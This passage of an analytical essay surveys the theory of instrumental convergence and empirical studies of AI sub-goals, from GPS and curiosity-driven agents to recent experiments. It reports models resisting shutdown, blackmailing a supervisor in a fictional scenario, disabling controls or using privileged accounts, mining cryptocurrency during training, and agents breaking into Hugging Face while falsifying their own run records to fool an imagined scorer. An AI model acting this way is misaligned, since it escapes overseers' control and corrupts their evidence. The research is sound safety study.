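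Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), responds to the argument that designers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. He accepts that some failure is likely, since a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. But he thinks nobody has shown that the failures will be severe enough to make a system accept human disempowerment. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model that can state the objection to a plan might not act on it during a long task with real tools.

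Agents may also want power without wanting much of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not necessarily wipe out every rival, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, which depends on an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. Sharadin disputes that the existing accounts support the dangerous form of convergence.

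### Which sub-goals survive random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from agents with random desires but finds fewer common sub-goals than Bostrom does. These agents tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that they tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might not keep them open, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

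A preference for certainty can arise even when an agent's values are random. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, so it is seldom very good or very bad. It is the best choice about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent each for A and B. This bias would not help much in predicting what a single agent will do.

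Goal preservation is also in dispute. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it. Whether this is convincing depends on what rationality demands. If an agent only has to take suitable means to its current goals, a robot that drops its delivery goal makes no mistake when it later leaves the parcels undelivered. But if the robot must maximise expected utility as measured by its current utility function, as a realistic agent does, it makes a mistake when it chooses to drop the goal.

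### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend the part of the thesis he thinks is right. His agents maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. He assumes almost nothing about their goals except that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agents are not indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

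How strongly this predicts behaviour depends on how the ranges compare. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything another does and something more. It is almost certain to choose the option if it extends what the agent can do in every direction. Survival usually counts as gaining power in at least the weaker sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed. Free information never narrows the range, since the agent can ignore it.

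Gallow warned that "power" is easily defined as something useful, which makes the thesis true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that even simple results can have practical consequences. If greater power in the stronger sense is always worth something, an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

He concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, and proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents prefer. In his example, there are four possible outcomes and the agent chooses between two abilities. It can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

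| Agent | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of raising one outcome | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Eliminate |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Raise |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Which ability gives an agent more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

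The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would sacrifice too much. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for such power and pursuing it is risky. Power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. If several friends would each accept any pizza topping that another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects conflict when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

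### What designers can anticipate

The theorems are most useful to designers who know the agent's surroundings but not its goal. In the parcel robot's building, designers could look for actions that close off many later ones, such as letting the battery run flat or driving into a lift that locks behind the robot. They can expect the robot to avoid such actions under many goals, if its task is long and its goal distinguishes between the options it would lose. They should also take seriously the possibility that it will avoid its off switch.

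The designers could not predict from any of this that the robot will ask the caretaker for the lift key. That sub-goal depends on the lift being locked, the caretaker having a key, and the robot knowing both. To predict it, the designers would have to model the particular task or run the planner. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the situation to playing against a much stronger chess program, where a person can predict who will win but not the program's next move. As with GPS, designers may foresee the broad kind of sub-goal but not the specific one, and the harm can depend on the specific one. For example, "obtain access" covers both asking the caretaker for a key and stealing it.

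### Whether the theorems need self-modification

The theorems do not assume that an agent can change its own code. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the agent outside the universe it acts on and give it a fixed utility function. They admit that this makes self-preservation and greater intelligence awkward to model. Turner and colleagues judge each policy by a single fixed reward function. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change. A reliable lock on the utility function would help to guarantee that certainty. Bostrom lists self-improvement as a sub-goal, but the arguments about staying switched on and gaining resources do not depend on it.

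In these models, a code restriction removes only some of an agent's options. Suppose one of the three rooms at the fork is a workshop where the robot would rewrite its code and run the new version forever. If the designers lock the workshop, three end states remain, two of them to the right. With independent random rewards, going right is now best two times out of three instead of three times out of four. To lower this to half, the designers would have to close a second room, unrelated to code.

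If the robot could pick the lock on the workshop, it would have another option, so counting arrangements would favour opening the door for the same reason that it favours staying on. This is close to Omohundro's conclusion that a capable system will look for a way past such a barrier. But the robot gains nothing by opening the door if the workshop is worth no more than the other rooms under its actual goal.

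## Sub-goals in trained systems whose weights are fixed, 2017–2026

GPS could form sub-goals because its designers wrote a procedure for it, but nobody writes such a procedure into a neural network. A training program adjusts the weights until the network performs well, and the trained network may contain something that works like a planner. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged once the network is in use, so it forms any sub-goals after that without a change to its code.

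The source of a trained system's sub-goals is harder to identify. A sub-goal comes from the *prompt* if a person wrote it into the instructions, from *training* if the weights incline the system to pursue it across many tasks, and from the *plan* if the system works out during a task that it would help. Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot and keeps sending it back to the charger. If the behaviour comes from a line about the battery in the instructions, deleting that line should end it. If the model worked out that deliveries need a charged battery, it should skip the charger once the last parcel has arrived. If training gave it a general tendency to protect its power supply, it should keep charging even then. Behaviour can have more than one source, and few experiments make all these comparisons.

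### How training can produce a planner

In reinforcement learning, a network acts and receives a reward, and a training program adjusts its weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The program measures only results. Weights that store a good response to each situation are enough when the network meets few situations, but when it meets too many to memorise, weights that predict where different moves lead and compare the outcomes will earn more reward, and training may produce such weights.

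In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described how a trained network could have an objective of its own, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well by an objective it represents. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches for good weights. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they called it a *mesa-optimiser*. The network's internal objective may differ from the reward, because training only tests how the network behaves on the training examples.

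Suppose designers train the parcel robot in buildings where every recipient sits by a window. A robot that plans routes to windows would earn the same reward as one that plans routes to recipients. If a recipient later sits in a windowless office, the window-seeking robot will plan competently but go to the wrong place. Reaching windows would be its final goal, even though nobody chose it, and locking the robot's weights would preserve that goal. Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training could produce such a system, but they had no example of one in an actual network.

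### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Evidence for the first half of the hypothesis, that training can produce a planner nobody wrote, came six years later. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. It ran three rounds of internal computation before each move, and earlier researchers had noticed that such networks solved more levels when given extra time to compute. A planner would improve with extra time, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might too.

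Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would keep track of the direction from which the player will next step onto each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. For many squares, neither will ever happen. To test whether the network held this information, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Their main probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, yet they predicted both facts far better than similar probes given only the board. A probe this simple is unlikely to compute a route by itself, so the network had probably already done so.

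The decoded predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once as the network computed, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the predictions became more accurate.

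To test whether the network used the routes it represented, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one of the boxes. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then altered its internal numbers during play. On the squares of the short route they added the pattern that a probe had associated with "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction they wanted. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

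| What the researchers redirected | Patterns they added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also worked fairly often, and their success rates varied widely, so the gap between the rows matters more than any single rate. The gap is large enough to show that the network used these representations to choose its moves. The representations developed during training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

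Getting a particular box to a particular square is a sub-goal of solving the level. It came from the plan, and the ability to plan came from training. The weights stayed the same even during the interventions, which changed only the temporary numbers that the network computes as it plays. These numbers serve the same function as the working space in GPS. The network's plans were for solving Sokoban, which is what the reward was for, so Bush and colleagues did not find a network with the wrong objective. They also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

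### Questions about survival

A language model gets its task in words, and its training text includes a great deal of writing about ambition, self-defence and rogue machines. If the model writes that it must avoid being switched off, it may have inferred this from its task, or it may be continuing a kind of story common in that text.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests whether models pursue the sub-goals Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. One example was a model that tried to copy itself after being asked to make money. The benchmark has 76 scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, self-replication and deception. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), each scenario gets one response, and a second model labels that response "convergence" if it proposes or endorses such a strategy.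 The score therefore measures the strategies a model suggests rather than its actions.

Researchers have since used the benchmark to look for the source of the suggestions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* adds a short instruction for or against such strategies to the end of each prompt and measures the difference in results. A larger difference means the result depends more on the prompt. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies the benchmark to versions of the model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training, which can show whether a particular stage of training raises the score. It also measures how often two judge models agree, because the score depends on the judge's reliability.

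In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents shared a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials with the default prompt, and in 16.7 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game. Four other models never attacked under either prompt. All these rates are multiples of a sixth, so they may come from as few as six trials each. GPT-4o's attacks were a means of getting energy, but they are poor evidence of a general drive to survive, because changing one word mostly removed the tendency and closely related models lacked it.

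*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a comparison that depends less on how a model talks about survival. The model receives the same performance figures twice, once as a system that is about to be replaced and once as the proposed replacement. If it recommends keeping the old system only when it plays that system, the figures cannot explain its choice. Even then, the prompt could be the cause, because the model may take arguing for itself to be part of the role.

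### The shutdown experiments and the reply

The best-known experiments gave models a chance to prevent a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the work of Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive assessment so far. Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

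OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests, which reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the model was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

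Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, concludes that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal, and that the resistance vanished when the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. Thorstad reports that the researchers also eliminated resistance in three leading models by strengthening the instruction and explaining that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Explaining the reason for the shutdown also worked, even though the reason was that the developers would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. If the models had mainly wanted to survive, this should have made them resist more.

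The reply is strong evidence against a trained survival drive in these models, but much weaker evidence against a sub-goal. A model that blocks a shutdown because it has problems left to solve is pursuing a means to its task, which is also how the DeepMind researchers explain the behaviour. Obeying a clearer instruction does not prove that the original one was ambiguous, because the model may have understood that staying on would help and then given the new instruction more weight. Grok 4's behaviour fits this explanation better, since it often kept blocking shutdown after the instruction had explicitly dealt with the conflict. The sub-goal came from the plan, and the wording of the prompt determined whether the model acted on it.

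Thorstad's other objections are to a bolder conclusion, that future systems will resist shutdown even when their actions would cause a catastrophe. He notes that the experiment involved one harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He is similarly cautious about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The blackmail was again a step in a plan, but the scenario had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of countering it.

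### When the honest route is blocked

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove the ambiguity. They built seven tasks that resemble ordinary computer work, each with an authorised route and a shortcut that a written policy normally forbids. Three of the tasks give an idea of the rest:

| Task | Authorised route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Export the weights and request an extension | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
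| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Submit it from an account with more privileges |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the official handover queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

Each task came in eight versions: a baseline, one that said someone was monitoring the agent, one that made the rule vague, two that raised the stakes, two that permitted the shortcut, and one that blocked the authorised route. Ten models each tried every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the final state of the files and services, so the result did not depend on a model's account of its own motives.

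The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of these cases, and three tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent. Blocking the authorised route had by far the clearest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 additional cases, as each version had 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

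This pattern suggests that the sub-goal came from the agent's plan for the task. An agent that had learned in training to seek resources or continued operation would have a reason to take the shortcut whether or not the authorised route was open. Most of these agents took it mainly when nothing else would complete the task, and usually not even then. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their label describes what an agent did, not why. The shortcuts were also concentrated in two related models, which suggests that training affects how readily a model breaks a rule to finish its work, even if it does not supply the particular sub-goal.

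### Unrequested mining during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the ROME model by a team associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a case in which the weights were not fixed. In the training system, one program manages the reinforcement learning, another runs the isolated environments in which the agent works, and a third passes text between the model and those environments. The agent attempts many tasks with real software tools, and the training program updates the model's weights according to the results.

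The team reported that during this process the agent used some of its available processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine. None of its tasks included instructions to do either. The team regarded both as side effects of using reinforcement learning to train an agent in tool use.

Mining would have helped the agent only if it could have spent the proceeds on its tasks, or at least expected to. Many readers nonetheless took the case as confirmation of the theory, because computing power and money are on the usual list of sub-goals that would help with almost any final goal. Without evidence that the agent planned to spend the proceeds, it remains possible that it was imitating commands from its training text or repeating something that happened to occur in successful attempts. The mining did not come from the prompt, but whether it came from training or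 a plan remains unclear.

The agent did not modify itself, even though its weights changed. The training program changed them by a rule the team had chosen, and the agent had no control over the changes. A ban on changing its own code would therefore not have prohibited anything it did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is mainly about one unreleased research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

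Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. The agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. However, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to get a passing score anyway. They found a way to communicate with one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

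The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Much of what the agents did next was meant to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing solutions. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI system assigned these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

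Breaking into Hugging Face was an unanticipated sub-goal that came from the agents' plan. They pursued it because they expected it to help, although nobody had asked for it and they knew it was outside their task. The prompt had told them to use one particular weakness, but they pursued a passing score by any method. The investigators did not examine how that preference arose, but training is a likely source because reinforcement learning rewards scores. On this reading, the agents formed an ordinary sub-goal to serve a final goal that differed somewhat from the one in their instructions.

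At least one agent weighed its options much as Yudkowsky's causal goal system would. It prepared an experiment on the scorer, then cancelled it because it estimated a chance of perhaps over 20 per cent that the experiment would ruin its own task, and under 5 per cent that the result would help it. Others went ahead with experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One of these still had a large budget and worried about giving up its chance of success, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead, and it reasoned that it probably had almost no chance anyway.

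Such sacrifices look more like detached sub-goals. Agents first contacted one another to get help with their own tasks, and some kept cooperating when it could no longer benefit those tasks. But OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, as one of its researchers pointed out, and many may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. If so, the cooperation came partly from training and partly from text that worked like a prompt, not from a detached sub-goal.

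These were evaluation runs, so the models' weights did not change, but some agents altered part of their scaffold. They tampered with the software that ran their commands so that the record would show false results. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such changes, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. A code restriction that covered the scaffold would have forbidden this tampering, but not the attack on another company's servers. The agents made these changes to alter the evidence of what they had done, a narrower purpose than the self-improvement Omohundro predicted. But the agents also tried to become more capable by seeking wider internet access, shared tools and administrator credentials, partly to help one another.

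Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis was often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under study. The broad sequence of events is well documented, but the account of the agents' goals deserves more caution.

### Temporary goals that persist

A clearer test for detached sub-goals has to give a system a temporary goal and check whether it stops pursuing that goal when it should. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. The final goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but they told the models to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. When the fund's assets passed a certain value, the models had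 to notice and start buying low-emission shares and selling the others.

Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of drift from 0 to 1. For drift through action, they compared the model's purchases after the switch with its purchases in a run that had no profit phase. If the model put 80 per cent of its available money into low-emission shares in that run, but only 60 per cent after a profit phase, it scored 0.2. The score for drift through inaction reflected how many of the high-emission shares the model failed to sell.

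The four models differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, which took up over 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost only the right shares but kept more and more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. When the simulation also included messages that urged the model towards profit, GPT-4o mini usually ended by describing a goal different from the one in its instructions.

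The sub-goal in this test came from the prompt, which makes its persistence easier to study. To test whether the models drifted because the instructions were too far back in the text, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores fell sharply. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

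If this explanation is right, the models kept acting on a sub-goal that had become detached from their main goal, but profit had not necessarily become a goal in itself. GPS discarded a sub-goal once it had achieved it, whereas a language model's *context*, the text it receives as input, retains every action it took toward a sub-goal, and each action serves as an example of what to do next. The same model, with its weights unchanged, would behave differently with a fresh context. An agent that saves its records for later tasks could carry the drift into those tasks.

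Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. When messages pressured the models to abandon their goal, all of them kept to it for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the older model's drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and 10 more after it should have stopped. Only GPT-5.1 then recovered fully and consistently within 10 steps.

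Most of the models that failed had identified the right goal. Much like Claude 3.5 Haiku, they invested new money correctly but did not sell the old shares. Unclear instructions caused some of these failures. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when told explicitly that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to be used for the goal. Unclear wording explained less of the drift in other models, whose scores were about the same or only slightly lower with the clearer prompt.

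Menon and colleagues also let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its original instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued their earlier pursuit of profit instead of following the new instructions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to low emissions, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

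## How a system with fixed code chooses what to investigate, 1991–2026

The models that managed an investment fund had a goal from the start, though some lost track of it. A system that does research has to decide which questions are worth pursuing before it can form sub-goals for answering them, so it needs a criterion for ranking questions. GPS did not have to choose which questions to pursue, and AM ranked its questions with a formula that Lenat had written.

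A criterion can come from designers, from training or from the work itself. The survey robot, for example, chooses between sites such as a harbour and a cave. If its designers put "add usefulness; subtract cost" in its code, or an equivalent line in its prompt, they wrote the criterion. If a language model controls the robot and prefers caves because its training text made them sound exciting, the criterion comes from training. If the robot surveys 20 sites, finds that those near fresh water yielded the most, and ranks later sites by their distance from fresh water, it formed the criterion during its work.

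A system's criterion for choosing what to investigate can come from written instructions, training, or the system's own work, and each source should leave different evidence. A written criterion appears in the program or the prompt. A trained criterion should reappear whenever the same model starts afresh, and may differ between models that get the same prompt. A criterion that the system formed during its work depends on its records, and should disappear if someone erases them.

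### Reward for improvement

Schmidhuber worked on artificial curiosity more than a decade before he described the Gödel machine. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) pairs a controller, which chooses actions, with a world model, which learns to predict their results. He had earlier proposed rewarding the controller whenever a prediction was wrong, so that it would seek out situations the model predicted badly and move on once the model had learned them. But if part of the world is random, the model can never learn to predict it, and the controller can collect reward there forever. The 1991 system therefore rewards the controller when the model's predictions improve, rather than when they are wrong.

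Suppose the survey robot can spend each day on the tides, which it already predicts well, on bird calls, which it could learn to predict, or on radio static, which is random. It tries each topic once and measures its prediction error on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Topic | Error before study | Error after study | Reward for error | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tides (already known) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
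| Bird calls (learnable) | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Radio static (noise) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A robot that seeks error picks the static and stays with it, because the error never falls. A robot that seeks improvement picks the bird calls. If every session halves the remaining error, the next six sessions bring improvements of 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6. If the robot expects each topic to bring the same improvement as last time, then after seven sessions on bird calls it switches, without any change to its rule, to the tides, where it expects an improvement of 1.

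Real measurements are less tidy, since the error on static might drop from 95 to 85 by chance. Schmidhuber's system therefore trained a second network to estimate how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and based the reward on changes in that estimate. If the network estimates the expected error, the reward at each step is:

reward = external reward + (estimated error before learning − estimated error after learning)

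The external reward is whatever the designers give for other tasks, if there are any. The controller tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less, so it may pass through familiar situations to reach something it can learn from.

Schmidhuber reports a test of a curious agent in an artificial 100-state world whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on states where its predictions could still improve. However, random exploration is a weak baseline, and the tenfold figure is the best case.

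The system can derive narrower criteria from the one Schmidhuber wrote. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of a world with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that the agent can easily learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box. Nobody wrote in this preference for red. Like EURISKO's "nearly extreme" rule, it is a criterion that the system formed itself and that serves an older, written one.

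The program can stay locked, but the world model has to learn, which means changing its weights if it is a neural network. If the designers froze those weights, the model's true improvement would be zero on every topic, so rewarding improvement would give the robot no reason to prefer one. The older reward for error would still differ between topics, but the reward for a given topic would never fall with study, because the model could not learn to predict that topic.

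### Systems that set their own tasks

PowerPlay (Schmidhuber, 2011) invents the problems it learns to solve. It searches for pairs consisting of a new task and a modified version of its current problem solver. It accepts a pair if it can show that the old solver fails at the task, while the new one succeeds and can still do every earlier task. Typical versions start with pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, and accept the first one that passes. Copying an input to the output may count as a worthwhile task at first, but not once the solver can do it. A task may also be to solve an old problem with less time or memory.

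The designers fix the test for accepting a task, and the search finds the tasks. PowerPlay depends on modification even more strictly than the curious controller does, because it accepts a new task only if the solver fails at it before being modified and succeeds afterward. If the solver could not change, PowerPlay could never accept a new task.

Researchers call agents that generate their own goals and learning signals *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end" (*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes a version in which the agent draws a goal from a range of possible goals at the start of each training episode, and a reward function scores its performance on that goal. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with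 Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, add that such an agent can build its own curriculum, moving from easy goals to harder ones. They also stress the importance of how the agent represents goals. A robot that can represent goals only as places can choose to reach the roof or the cellar, but not to find out who lives in the building. An agent can therefore choose its own goals even when somebody else supplied the range of goals and the criterion for success.

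Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent rewarded for learning could spend forever rearranging cutlery into slightly new patterns, because it would learn something each time. They argue that hand-written formulas for what is interesting keep failing in such ways, so they use a language model instead. They give it a description of the environment and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and ask which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI first weights tasks by learning progress, then multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. Suppose "collect seven pieces of wood" has a weight of 0.3 and "make a stone pickaxe" has a weight of 0.1. If the model labels the wood task boring, its weight falls to 0.0003, and the agent practises the pickaxe task about 333 times as often.

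Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, each of which repeated an interesting task several times, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time, and the table gives the median of ten runs.

| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
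|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 14 | 82 |

The agent did nearly as well with the language model as with an ideal judge of which tasks were interesting. But the researchers had decided what counted as interesting, and it is fairly obvious that making a new tool is more interesting than collecting more wood. The result shows that the model's judgement matches a common human one, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a promising scientific question.

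OMNI's criterion for what is interesting comes mostly from the language model's training. The researchers asked for "interestingly different skills" and gave some examples, but did not define "interesting". In a later experiment in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also proposed the tasks and specified how to check whether the agent had completed them. Given that the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, it suggested slicing the potato. A follow-up system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), compares each proposed task with the most similar ones in an archive before a model judges whether it is interestingly new. As the archive grows, the model may judge a task boring that it would have judged interesting earlier, even though its weights are the same.

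### Agents with nothing to do

OMNI's language model chose tasks for another agent to learn, while *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied what language models choose to do themselves. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent worked in cycles, and its final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. It could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It could not run code or act on the outside world.

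Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 set out to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with pheromones, and some search algorithms imitate this. While studying how these algorithms fail, the agent proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, went through the code step by step and identified four bugs. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. An Opus agent began with the ship of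 Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

All the models had the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain why GPT-5 always built things and Opus never did. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for the patterns. However, each model had only three runs, and the low randomness settings would make those runs more alike. Grok 4 still behaved differently each time with its randomness setting at zero. The operator's replies may account for some of the variation. One Opus agent asked the operator about the "win condition" of their exchange, learned that the operator was mortal, and turned to the idea that limited time gives things meaning.

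The o3 agent's move from ants to negative pheromones also shows how work can redirect an inquiry, since the new topic came from what the agent had found and noted. But there is no sign that its standard for choosing topics changed. None of the agents asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue past the end of the session, although their few tools gave them little opportunity to extend it.

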